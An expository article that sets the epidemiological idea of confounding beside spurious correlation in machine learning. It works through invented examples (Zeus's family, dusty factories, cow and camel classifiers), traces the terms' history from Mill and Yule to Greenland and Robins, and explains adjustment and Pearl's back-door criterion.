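# Confounding in causal inference and spurious correlation in machine learning

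## Causal effects, associations and predictions

Confounding is one of the main ways a study of cause and effect goes wrong. An epidemiologist compares people who had some exposure, such as a drug or a habit, with people who did not, and finds more disease among the exposed. The exposure may have caused the difference, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways that affect the risk of disease. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) informally describes the resulting bias as a mixing of the effects of extraneous factors with the effect of interest.

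Machine learning researchers have a similar-sounding worry. A model can do well on the data its developers collected by relying on features it should not need for the task, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the right answer a spurious correlation, and sometimes call the feature a confounder. Judging whether the two fields share a problem or only a term is hard without a common vocabulary, which begins with the difference between an association and an effect.

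### Associations and effects

Two variables are associated when information about one helps to predict the other. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, use an invented population: 20 members of Zeus's extended family, 13 of whom receive a heart transplant. Of those 13, 7 die. Of the 7 who get no transplant, 3 die. Write A for the exposure (1 for a transplant, 0 for none) and Y for the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The risk of death given a transplant, Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1), is then 7/13 or about 54%, and the risk given no transplant, Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0), is 3/7 or about 43%. The risks differ, so transplant and death are associated. (Twenty is a small number, and Hernán and Robins ask the reader to imagine a billion copies of each god, which takes chance out of the picture.)

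A causal effect compares what would happen to a unit under one exposure with what would happen to the same unit under a different one. These are the unit's potential outcomes, here Y(1) with a transplant and Y(0) without, and the effect is the contrast between them, for instance Y(1) − Y(0). Greenland and colleagues credit the formal version of the idea to a 1923 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In the example, Zeus dies with a new heart and would have lived without it, so the transplant has an effect on him. Hera survives either way, so it has no effect on her.

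Since the population is invented, we know both potential outcomes for everyone. Ten of the 20 individuals would die if all had a transplant, and 10 would die if none did, so the average causal effect is zero. The operation still changes the outcome for 12 individuals, killing 6 and saving 6.

So the data contain an association but no average effect. If nobody had received a heart, 7 of the 13 people in the transplant group would still have died, compared with 3 of the 7 in the other group. The whole difference in risk existed before the operations, as one would expect if surgeons operate on the sickest patients. Confusing association with effect can harm patients. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high risk of cardiovascular death, so those who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't.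 A physician who interprets the second figure as an effect will withhold a drug that saves lives.

Real data never fill both columns of the table for the same person. Zeus received the heart transplant, so his Y(1) is observed and his Y(0) is missing. Giving one person both treatments in turn solves this problem only under strong assumptions, for example that the first treatment no longer has any effect by the time of the second. Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid, have objected that a theory built on outcomes that never occurred must rest partly on assumptions no data can test. Greenland and colleagues agree but consider this a strength, because many causal questions cannot be answered without such assumptions and it is better to make them explicit.

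The objection is also weaker for averages than for individuals. If a coin flip determines who gets a transplant, the people who get one do not differ systematically from the rest in their potential outcomes. The difference in risk between the groups then estimates the average effect, even though no one has observed both outcomes for any single person. Epidemiologists often cannot assign an exposure at random, so they need to know or assume something about how people came to be exposed.

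### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a way to write such knowledge down. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second for at least some units. Association can travel along the paths between variables whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it carries association and closed if it does not. An analyst can change which paths are open by conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at units with the same value of it, such as nonsmokers. Three arrangements of three variables are enough to work out the rules for which paths are open. The examples here come from Hernán and Robins.

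In a chain, the middle variable passes an effect along. Aspirin reduces the clumping of blood platelets, which in turn lowers the risk of heart disease:

aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease

The path from aspirin through platelet clumping to heart disease is open, so aspirin and heart disease are associated. Conditioning on clumping closes the path. Among people with little clumping, the risk of heart disease is low whether or not they took aspirin, so if aspirin works only by reducing clumping, knowing whether someone took it doesn't help predict their risk.

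With a common cause the middle variable affects both of the others:

carrying a lighter ← smoking → lung cancer

Carrying a lighter does not cause lung cancer, but it predicts the disease because people who carry one are more likely to smoke. The path between lighters and cancer through smoking is also open. Conditioning on smoking closes it, so among nonsmokers, carrying a lighter does not predict lung cancer.

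A common effect, or collider, behaves in the opposite way. Suppose a certain genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and neither influences the other:

genetic variant → heart disease ← smoking

Here the path starts out closed, so knowing whether a child carries the variant does not help to predict whether the child will take up smoking. Conditioning on heart disease opens the path. In an extreme case, half the population has the variant, half smokes, the two are independent, and people develop heart disease exactly when they carry the variant, smoke, or both. Half of the patients with the variant then smoke, while all of the patients without it do, because only smoking could have made them ill. A researcher who recruits only from a cardiac ward will therefore find a strong association between the variant and smoking, even though the two are independent in the general population.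 Conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as taking a drug prescribed for heart disease, also opens the path.

Longer paths follow the same rules. A path is closed if it contains a chain variable or common cause on which the analyst has conditioned, or a collider where the analyst has conditioned on neither the collider nor any of its effects, direct or indirect. Judea Pearl proved that two variables are independent when every path between them is closed, assuming each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are known. An open path normally means an association, though effects in opposite directions can cancel exactly. Pearl's back-door criterion, described later, uses these rules to identify the variables an analyst should adjust for.

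In both the chain and the common cause, the association disappears once the analyst conditions on the middle variable. Conditioning is right in the lighter example, because the association was never an effect, but wrong in the aspirin example, because it hides a real benefit. The analyst cannot distinguish the two situations from the three columns of numbers alone, and so must use knowledge of the subject to draw the arrows.

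### What a classifier learns

Prediction does not require a causal relationship. A life insurer with no information on smoking could sensibly use lighters to forecast lung cancer, but it would be wrong to hand out matches instead of lighters in the hope of preventing the disease. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense of non-causal, but stable enough to forecast tides from moonlight fairly well.

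The standard illustration of a predictor that fails is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Developers label photographs "cow" or "camel" and train a network on them. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

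How training leads there is fairly simple. The developers choose a loss function, which scores each prediction against the true label, and adjust the model until its average loss on the sample is small:

average loss = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ its label, f the model and n the number of pictures. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this procedure, empirical risk minimisation, as the core of supervised learning. The procedure uses the sample average as an estimate of the average over the whole population of pictures. This is usually justified by assuming that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the pictures the model will later be used on.

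Now suppose that among pictures of a certain kind a share p show cows, and that the model answers each of them with the number v as its probability of "cow". With the squared error as the loss, the average is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on v, so the loss is smallest when the model's output v equals p, the true probability of the label given the input. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, has the same property, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They add that real training only approximates this ideal, because developers search a limited family of models. Even logistic regression, a simple and very common method, can produce badly wrong probabilities. Small samples make the approximation worse.

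Causation appears nowhere in the calculation. Any feature that shifts the probability of the label is worth using, whatever the reason for the shift. Some made-up numbers show how far this goes. Let cows and camels be equally common, with 90% of cows on grass and 90% of camels on sand. Let the model also read the animal's shape, but imperfectly, so that the shape looks right for the species in 85% of pictures of either animal, whatever the background. Then for a cow-shaped animal on sand,

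Pr(cow) = (0.85 × 0.1) / (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.39

and the best possible answer is "camel". A model that gives this answer has made no mistake about its training distribution. If it could read shape correctly 95% of the time, the figure would be 0.68 and the answer "cow".

### When the data change

A predictive model can fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of its training data and that of the data on which people test or use it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies these shifts by what changes. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, and concept shift is a change in the probability of the label given the features.

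Suppose the cow and camel classifier is used on a beach where both animals are equally common and every picture has sand in it. The background now carries no information, and a cow-shaped animal is a cow with probability 0.85, but the model still predicts 0.39. In terms of the two features, shape and background, this is a concept shift, because the probability of the label given those features has changed, even though the definition of a cow has not. In terms of the full picture, only the mix of pictures has changed. A person can nearly always tell a cow from a camel whatever the background, so the pixels determine the label both before and after the move. On that description, the ideal classifier would still work on the beach, and this model fails because it extracted too little information about the animal. How to address a given failure depends a good deal on which description fits it.

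The thought experiment is based on a real study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which discusses cows but not camels. The paper includes photographs in which an image-recognition system missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. Its main evidence comes from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one place so that the background hardly varies. Classification error was 19% at locations in the training data and 41% at new ones.

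More recent models have the same weakness, though its extent is easy to overstate. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. They edited photographs of 33 kinds of object to put each object in front of 20 different backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, though some of this drop may be due to the editing. Several classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. They also examined CLIP's errors on existing collections of photographs. They traced only 9.1% of errors to the background on ImageNet, a large general collection, and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set assembled to expose this weakness. Confusion between look-alike categories was far more common.

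Models that answer questions about images can also rely on misleading cues, for instance by inferring rain from an umbrella on a sunny day. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025, on synthetic images built around 124 such cues. The models answered between 23% and 51% of these questions correctly, compared with 64% to 85% of ordinary questions. The study included only cues that had lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more, so the results show that such errors happen but give little indication of how often.

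Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, say that spurious features are predictive in the training data but are "not causally linked and thus fail to generalize". The "thus" conflates a claim about causes, which are what concern epidemiologists, with a claim about how well predictions generalize. A correlation can generalize well even when neither variable causes the other, as with the tides and moonlight.

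Someone who concludes that lighters cause lung cancer has answered a causal question incorrectly, even if the association holds in every country. The cow and camel classifier was making predictions rather than answering a causal question, and its predictions were good for pictures from the same source as its training data but bad for pictures taken on a beach. Both relied on an association that arose from something other than what they were supposed to track. Smoking produced the association in the first case, and the habits of photographers and livestock produced it in the second. These may be the same error or two different errors that look alike.

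## Confounding as a mixing of effects

Epidemiologists call the mistake about lighters confounding. Greenland and colleagues described it informally as "a mixing of effects", a phrase already in use. *History of the modern epidemiological concept of confounding* (Morabia, 2011) quotes the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who had used the same phrase.

The metaphor of mixing conveys the general idea of confounding, but researchers can't use it to measure the bias or determine exactly when there is none. Sander Greenland and James Robins published a formal definition in 1986, nearly a century and a half after John Stuart Mill discussed the problem. For part of that time, confounding was commonly called "spurious association", so this history is relevant to whether "confounding" in epidemiology and "spurious correlation" in machine learning were ever separate terms.

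### The word and its relatives

"Confound" comes from the medieval Latin *confundere*, to pour together. Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*, adds that by the sixteenth century the English word also meant to confuse or fail to distinguish, and that from the 1700s people used it as a mild curse. The first technical use he knows of is by the statistician R. A. Fisher, who used the word for mixing effects deliberately.

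Suppose an agronomist wants to test nitrogen, phosphate and potash, each either present or absent. That makes eight combinations, but she has only four plots. She gives nitrogen alone to one plot, phosphate alone to another, potash alone to a third and all three to the last. To estimate the effect of nitrogen, she compares the two plots that have it with the two that don't. But the plots with nitrogen are also the plots where phosphate and potash are both present or both absent, so the same comparison also measures whether those two work differently together than apart. She can't separate the two effects. If she is confident that phosphate and potash don't interact, she can attribute the difference to nitrogen while using half the land that all eight combinations would need. Fisher gave about 40 of the 260 pages of his book on experimental design to plans of this kind.

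Statisticians still use "confounding" this way, though some prefer "aliasing". Greenland and colleagues list this as one of three meanings of the word, along with bias in estimating an effect and a failure of collapsibility, which a later section discusses. *Confounding in health research* (2001) identifies at least four meanings. Epidemiologists usually use the word to mean the bias.

Researchers worried about that bias long before they had a word for it. In 1854, Londoners supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company drank polluted Thames water and died of cholera at a high rate, while customers of the Lambeth company had cleaner water and a low death rate. John Snow blamed the water. Contemporaries such as William Farr, who blamed bad air, thought that the two companies' customers also differed in income, housing quality and height above sea level. Snow looked for neighbourhoods where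 adjacent houses had different suppliers. He also argued that some 300,000 people had not chosen their company and mostly did not know which one they had. As Morabia points out, Snow could only argue that the groups were comparable, because the techniques for making them comparable came later.

Mill had by then used the word itself, requiring in 1843 that no known circumstance in an experiment have "effects susceptible of being confounded with those of the agents" under study. In his day, an experiment was any observation in which the observer controlled some of the circumstances, with or without a control group. Greenland and colleagues take Mill to be describing a mistaken attribution. The observer expects a certain outcome without the agents and sees a different one. If another circumstance caused the difference and he attributes it to the agents, he has confounded their effects. They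 think most modern writers have the same idea, except that the expectation now comes from a group of people who were not exposed.

Morabia instead reads Mill as concerned with interaction, in which causes change one another's effects, and quotes Mill's phrase "modifying the effects of one another". For example, a drug might help men and harm women. A researcher who pools the sexes may find no effect and miss this important difference, but the pooled figure is still a correct average if the treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of men and women. If the researcher mistakes the effects of another cause for the drug's, the figure is wrong. Mill's rule for experiments better fits the reading of Greenland and colleagues, since an observer can mistake a circumstance's effects for the agent's even when the circumstance doesn't change how the agent works. But the phrase Morabia quotes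 is also Mill's, and Mill may not have distinguished the two ideas.

### "Spurious correlation" and "fictitious association"

Karl Pearson and Udny Yule were the first to work out the arithmetic of mixing. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) credits them with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. Pearson noticed that a mixture of different groups can show a correlation even if none of the groups does. He wrote that such a correlation "may properly be called spurious", in a passage that Judea Pearl quotes on a lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*.

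Yule (1903), in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, described the counterpart for yes-or-no attributes. Suppose a disease kills women more often than men, and doctors give a new antitoxin mostly to men. The records will then show a "fictitious association" between antitoxin and cure, even if the antitoxin is useless. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a similar example in a 1939 textbook, and Morabia reprints the figures:

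| | Died, treated | Died, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Women | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 32 of 120 (27%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The treatment makes no difference to men or to women, yet it seems to save lives in the bottom row. Most of the men received it, and most of the women did not.

Yule worked out how large the illusion is. Let N be the number of patients, T the number treated, D the number who died and M the number of men. Write TD for the number who were treated and died, and TM and DM in the same way. If treatment and death are independent among the men and also among the women, then

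TD − T·D/N = N × (TM − T·M/N) × (DM − D·M/N) / (M × (N − M))

The left side is the number of deaths among the treated minus the number expected if treatment and death were unrelated. The first bracket on the right is the surplus of men among the treated, and the second is the surplus of deaths among men. In Hill's example, the treated include 80 men when 62.9 would be expected, a surplus of 17.1. Deaths among men number 22 when 32.5 would be expected, a shortfall of 10.5. The formula gives −3.4, which equals the 32 deaths among the treated minus the expected 35.4.

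Because the two brackets multiply, the fictitious association disappears when either of them is zero. Unequal numbers of men do no harm if men and women are equally likely to die, and a difference in death rates does no harm if the same share of each sex gets the treatment. Yule therefore told experimenters to treat the same proportion of both. His textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, warns of a further trap. Doctors may pick the milder cases for treatment, perhaps without realising it, which makes a useless treatment look good. (The aspirin example in the previous section has the same structure with the sign reversed, since there the doctors treated the people at highest risk.)

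However, the formula contains only counts, so it cannot distinguish a confounder from a link in a causal chain, like platelet clumping in the aspirin example. Yule could call his association fictitious because he knew that an antitoxin does not change a patient's sex. Greenland and colleagues say that Yule and Pearson struggled with spurious correlation because they had no formal model of a causal effect.

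Nor did the two men keep words like "spurious" and "illusory" for this one problem. Pearson also applied "spurious correlation" to ratios. Suppose someone measures three kinds of bone, groups the measurements in threes at random, and divides the first two in each group by the third. The lengths are unrelated, but the ratios are correlated because they share a denominator. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the approximate size of the correlation as

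v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

where each v is the standard deviation of a measurement divided by its mean. If all three are equal the correlation is 0.5. It is a perfectly good correlation between the ratios, and a person who knew one ratio could use it to predict the other. The mistake would be to conclude that the bones themselves are related.

Yule's other extension covers errors made by the observer. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains that an observer whose attention wanders will tend to notice two attributes together or miss them both, so the two will be associated in the record. Epidemiologists would now call this information bias. According to Vandenbroucke, they reserve "confounding" for the influence of other factors that actually affect the disease, such as age or habits, though he admits that the distinction is not always clear in practice. "Spurious" was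 therefore the broader word from early on, describing an association that would mislead someone about a particular question.

The sociologist Leslie Kish brought "confounding" closer to its present meaning in 1959. He sorted the variables in a study into four classes: those the researcher wants to know about, and extraneous variables that are either controlled, uncontrolled and confounded with the first class, or dealt with by randomisation. Kish wanted to avoid confounding, whereas Fisher had used it. Vandenbroucke is not certain how the term then reached epidemiology. Morabia finds it in epidemiological articles and textbooks from the 1970s and also suspects Kish's influence.

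Greenland and Robins (2009) recall in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that many observational researchers in sociology and epidemiology knew the key ideas of confounding well but commonly used the older term "spurious association". Jerome Cornfield, who did as much as anyone to clarify the subject, wrote two of its classic papers without using the word "confounding".

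### Dividing an association into two parts

Greenland and Robins (1986) defined confounding using potential outcomes. Their definition is based only on the groups being compared and what would have happened to them under a different exposure, with no reference to a third variable such as sex or smoking.

Let A be a group of people who were exposed to something and B a group who were not. Write A₁ for the risk of disease in A with the exposure, and A₀ for the risk that A would have had without it. Write B₀ for the risk in B without the exposure. The effect of the exposure on group A is A₁ − A₀. No one can observe A₀, because everyone in A was exposed, so the researcher uses B₀ in its place and calculates A₁ − B₀. Adding and subtracting A₀ shows what this substitution does:

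A₁ − B₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − B₀)

The left side is the association. The first bracket is the effect in A, and the second is the confounding, which is the difference that A and B would have shown if neither had been exposed. There is no confounding if A₀ = B₀.

Take some invented numbers. A is the workforce of a dusty factory, B is the workforce of a clean one, and the outcome is lung disease within ten years. In A 60% of the workers smoke, and in B 20% do. Without dust, 20% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers would get the disease. Dust adds 2 percentage points to anyone's risk. Then

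A₀ = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

A₁ = 14% + 2% = 16%

B₀ = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Disease is twice as common in the dusty factory as in the clean one, a difference of 8 percentage points. Dust accounts for 2 of those points and confounding for the other 6.

"Mixing of effects" here means that the 8-point difference between the factories combines the effect of dust with 6 points due to smoking, which is more common at the dusty factory. A researcher who compares 16% with 8% sees only the total. The two figures would be the same if dust had an effect of 8 points and there were no confounding, or if dust had no effect and confounding added all 8 points. Dust could even protect the workers, if confounding added more than 8 points.

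Epidemiologists often work with ratios of risks, which split in the same way:

A₁/B₀ = (A₁/A₀) × (A₀/B₀)

In the factories, the observed ratio of 2 is a true ratio of about 1.14 multiplied by a confounding ratio of 1.75. Expressing confounding as a ratio helps explain an argument about cigarettes. In the 1950s, researchers found about ten times as much lung cancer in smokers as in nonsmokers. Fisher suggested that some underlying constitution might cause both the cancer and the urge to smoke. Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 that such a factor would have to increase lung cancer more than tenfold to explain the difference.

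The algebra is short. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the hidden constitution multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. Let a be the share of smokers who have it and b the share of nonsmokers. The confounding ratio is then

A₀/B₀ = (1 + (r − 1)a) / (1 + (r − 1)b)

For r above 1, this ratio is never larger than r, and it equals r only if every smoker has the constitution and no nonsmoker does. To produce a ratio of 10, r must therefore be at least 10, and realistically much larger. The constitution must also be more than ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If the shares were 60% and 20%, as they are for smoking in the two factories, the ratio would stay below 3 however large r was. According to Vandenbroucke, Cornfield's group challenged the sceptics to name an agent that could produce the tenfold difference. He concludes that anyone who dismisses a study as confounded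 should name the confounder and say how strong its effect is. That seems fair for a tenfold difference, but the ratio for the factories is only 2, and ordinary differences in smoking are enough to explain most of it.

### What follows from the definition

Greenland and Robins call two groups exchangeable if they would have the same outcomes whenever they had the same exposure. Estimating the effect on group A requires only that A₀ = B₀, even if the groups would have reacted differently to the dust. Greenland and Robins call this weaker condition partial exchangeability.

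The same association can therefore be confounded for one population and not for another. The 1986 paper sorted people into four types. The "doomed" get the disease with or without the exposure, the "immune" never get it, the "causative" get it only if exposed, and the "preventive" get it only if unexposed. Suppose instead that 8% of both workforces are doomed, 2% of A and 10% of B are causative, perhaps because people with sensitive lungs avoid dusty work, and no one is preventive. Then A₁ is 10% and B₀ is 8%, and the difference of 2 points is the effect of dust on the workers in A. A court could use this figure to decide whether dust had harmed them. But if the owners of the clean factory used it to predict what dust would do to their own workers, they would underestimate the effect by a factor of five, because the risk in B would rise by 10 points, from 8% to 18%.

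Confounding also depends on which outcome the researcher measures, so it makes little sense to call two groups confounded without naming the outcome. Greenland and colleagues discuss a comparison of breast cancer patients on a new hormone therapy with others on a placebo. Suppose that if both groups took the placebo, 60% of the hormone therapy group and 70% of the placebo group would survive five years, but 40% of each would survive ten. Then only the five-year comparison is confounded. They add that one should generally expect no confounding for 200-year survival, because no treatment is likely to raise it above zero.

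Greenland and colleagues show that a difference between the groups in something that affects the disease is necessary for confounding but not sufficient, because several differences can cancel. In the original factories, if being over 50 added 10 points to anyone's risk, on top of smoking, and 20% of A and 80% of B were over 50, age would add 2 points to A₀ and 8 points to B₀. Both would then be 16%, and there would be no confounding, although the two workforces would differ greatly in both smoking and age. Comparing only smokers with smokers would bring the confounding back, since the unexposed risk among smokers would be 22% in A and 28% in B. Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation may not be, so even a long list of differences between two groups does not show how biased the comparison is.

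Confounding comes from differences in the risk people already had when the exposure occurred. Greenland and Robins complain that researchers often overlooked this. For instance, researchers studying diet and heart disease used to treat blood pressure and cholesterol as confounders even when they measured them after the diet, which can hide part of the diet's effect.

### Chance and the randomised trial

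Randomisation, like the coin flip in the previous section, is the standard protection against confounding, but it works only on average. Greenland and Robins defined confounding by the groups a study actually has, so a randomised study can still be confounded if a fair coin happens to produce unequal groups.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 40 people, 16 of them smokers, to two arms of 20. As before, the untreated risk is 20% for smokers and 5% for nonsmokers. The most likely split is 8 smokers in each arm, but this happens only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, one arm has at least 10 smokers and the other at most 6. With 10 and 6, the untreated risks are 12.5% and 9.5%, so the trial has 3 percentage points of confounding, which is more than the effect of dust in the factories.

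Larger trials have much less chance imbalance. The standard deviation of the gap due to smoking is about 2.4 points in a trial of 40 people and 0.23 points in a trial of 4,000 with the same share of smokers. A properly calculated confidence interval allows for the gap that chance is likely to have left, including the part due to factors no one has measured.

The University Group Diabetes Program, a randomised trial, set off an argument about this in the 1970s. Patients assigned to certain glucose-lowering tablets had more cardiac deaths than patients on insulin or on diet alone. Critics pointed out that the tablet group had been slightly worse off at the start. It was a little older and more obese, and had somewhat more men and more patients with a history of angina. Cornfield responded by using the patients' initial characteristics to estimate each group's prognosis apart from treatment,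 rather than by appealing to randomisation. The groups' prognoses differed much less than their death rates, and the result hardly changed when he compared patients with similar predicted risks. In the notation above, he estimated A₀ − B₀ and found it too small to account for A₁ − B₀. Both his answer and the critics' complaint covered only the characteristics he had data on.

Trials can be confounded not only by chance but also by patients dropping out or doctors finding ways around the assignment. Greenland and colleagues imagine two drugs that both work perfectly, one of which causes a harmless but unpleasant flush. Only 70% of patients keep taking that one, while everyone takes the other. Comparing the groups as assigned will make the drugs appear to differ in effectiveness, although they don't.

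### Does "no confounding" describe the groups or the mechanism?

Not everyone would call the unlucky trial of 40 people confounded. Greenland and colleagues report that the statistician Donald Rubin calls a mechanism for assigning treatments "unconfounded" if it assigns them independently of people's potential outcomes. A fair lottery meets this definition whatever allocation it produces. Greenland and colleagues prefer to call such a mechanism "unbiased", as Fisher did, and to reserve "unconfounded" for the allocation.

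According to Greenland and Robins, Pearl's usage is close to Rubin's. Pearl says there is "no confounding" when the exposure is independent of the potential outcomes within levels of the variables the analyst adjusts for. Like Rubin's, this definition describes the process that generated the exposures. But Pearl also co-authored the 1999 paper, which defines confounding by the groups. Both usages agree on the arithmetic. With 10 smokers in one arm and 6 in the other, Rubin can describe an unconfounded assignment with a random error of 3 points, while Greenland can describe an unbiased assignment that produced 3 points of confounding.

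Greenland and Robins appeal partly to tradition, since epidemiologists and sociologists had long used "confounding" to mean a difference between actual groups. They also argue on practical grounds that the analyst of a trial has only one allocation to deal with, so it doesn't help that the imbalance would average out over trials that no one will run. In a trial where everyone had a 50% chance of treatment, adjusting for that true probability changes nothing. If the analyst instead estimates the probability from the actual allocation, using characteristics such as age and smoking, the adjustment accounts for chance imbalances in those characteristics, and estimates of the treatment effect tend to be better.

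Greenland and Robins also argue, less convincingly, that exchangeability depends on the observer's information. Before the lottery, an observer has no reason to expect more disease in one arm than in the other, but seeing 10 smokers in one and 6 in the other provides a reason. They conclude that the evaluation of confounding is "equally subjective". But they also define confounding as a difference between A₀ and B₀, which is a fact about the groups and does not depend on what anyone knows. It would be clearer to say that people with different information can reasonably disagree about how large that difference is.

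The case for the other usage is that hardly any study is free of confounding in the sense of Greenland and Robins. Greenland and colleagues say that A₀ = B₀ is not a realistic assumption even for a perfectly executed trial. If both a good trial and the comparison of the two factories count as confounded, the word no longer marks the most important difference between them. In the trial, the gap between A₀ and B₀ tends to shrink as more people enrol. In the factories, recruiting a hundred times as many workers would not change the 6 points, because that difference comes from which workers take which job.

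In a small trial, it matters which meaning an author intends. Greenland and Robins accept that the two are equivalent in practice for very large samples, because only the systematic part is left. The association between cows and grass is also systematic, so a million more photographs from the same sources would not weaken it.

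## When adjustment removes confounding

Comparing smokers with smokers and nonsmokers with nonsmokers across the two factories removes all 6 points of confounding. In the dusty factory, 22% of smokers and 7% of nonsmokers get lung disease, compared with 20% and 5% in the clean one. Both comparisons give a difference of 2 points, which is the true effect of the dust.

This is adjustment in its simplest form. It works because smoking is the only thing that both affects the lungs and differs between these invented workforces. With real data, the researcher has to choose which variables to adjust for, and a bad choice can leave the bias in place or introduce new bias.

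### Three conditions and a formula

As in the heart transplant example, let A be the exposure, with A = 1 for working in the dusty factory and A = 0 for working in the clean one. Let L be the variable or set of variables to adjust for, here smoking. Hernán and Robins give three conditions under which data on A, L and the outcome Y determine the average effect.

Conditional exchangeability means that within each level of L, the potential outcomes are independent of the exposure. It requires that smokers in the dusty factory and smokers in the clean one would have the same risks under the same working conditions, and likewise for nonsmokers. Positivity means that every level of exposure has a nonzero probability at every level of L in the population. If the clean factory refused to hire smokers, we would have no data on how smokers fare without dust. Consistency means that the observed outcome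 of a person with exposure a is that person's potential outcome Y(a).

The risk if everyone had exposure a then follows in three lines, where Σ adds up over the levels l of L:

Pr(Y(a) = 1) = Σ Pr(Y(a) = 1 | L = l) × Pr(L = l)

= Σ Pr(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, L = l) × Pr(L = l)

= Σ Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) × Pr(L = l)

The first line averages over smokers and nonsmokers. Exchangeability justifies the next step, because among people with the same L, those who had exposure a are comparable to the rest. Consistency then lets us replace the potential outcome with the observed one, and positivity ensures that each group in the formula contains people. The last line is the adjustment formula, which epidemiologists also call standardisation.

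Suppose the two factories employ equal numbers of people, so that 40% of the combined workforce smokes. The formula gives

risk if everyone worked in dust = 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 7% = 13%

risk if no one did = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

Adjustment reduces the difference from 8 points to 2. The adjusted risk ratio is 13/11, or about 1.18. This is slightly higher than the ratio of 1.14 for the dusty factory's own workers, because the combined workforce has a smaller share of smokers and so a lower baseline risk.

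The same method gives the correct result for Zeus's family, where heart transplants had no average effect but the people who received them died more often. Three quarters of the critically ill relatives received a heart, compared with half of the others. Adjusting for critical illness gives a risk ratio of exactly 1.

Researchers can sometimes check positivity by looking for people with each exposure at each level of L. They can't check exchangeability, because that would require knowing how the people who got a heart would have done without one. Hernán and Robins imagine that surgeons prefer to operate on nonsmokers and that the investigators don't know this. Among the critically ill, transplant recipients would then be less likely to smoke than the other patients, and the investigators couldn't detect this from their data. Surgeons also choose patients whose tissue type matches the donor's,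 but an analyst can ignore tissue type if it doesn't help predict mortality once illness and treatment are known.

Consistency requires a reasonably precise definition of the exposure. "Working in dust" could mean an hour a day with a mask or ten hours without one, and a worker's Y(1) may differ between the two. The notation also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's exposures, which is often false for vaccines.

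### The back-door criterion

Exchangeability is hard to judge directly when there are more than a few variables. Judea Pearl's back-door criterion replaces that judgement with a check on a causal diagram. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, state it as two requirements. The adjustment set must contain no variable that the exposure affects, directly or indirectly. It must also close every back-door path, which is any path from exposure to outcome that begins with an arrow into the exposure. If both hold, the adjustment formula gives the correct causal effect regardless of how strong the effects in the diagram are.

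*Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) describes a hypothetical study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in first-graders. In its causal diagram, air pollution affects how reactive a child's airways are and whether the child gets antihistamines. Sex affects airway reactivity and asthma. Airway reactivity affects both antihistamine use and asthma, and antihistamines may affect asthma. The diagram has no other arrows.

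We can check for confounding by deleting the arrow from antihistamines to asthma and looking for open paths that still connect them. Four paths remain, and each has an arrow pointing into antihistamine use. The table shows whether each one is open or blocked under different adjustment sets.

| Back-door path | No adjustment | Reactivity | Pollution and sex | Reactivity and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
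| antihistamine ← reactivity → asthma | open | closed | open | closed |
| antihistamine ← pollution → reactivity → asthma | open | closed | closed | closed |
| antihistamine ← reactivity ← sex → asthma | open | closed | closed | closed |
| antihistamine ← pollution → reactivity ← sex → asthma | closed | open | closed | closed |

Adjusting for reactivity alone closes the three open paths but opens the last one, because reactivity is a collider on it. If boys tend to have more reactive airways, for instance, then among children with reactive airways, girls are more likely than boys to live in polluted air. This association between sex and pollution creates a noncausal association between antihistamines and asthma. Adjusting for either sex or pollution as well closes the path again. Adjusting for sex and pollution without reactivity is not enough to remove the confounding.

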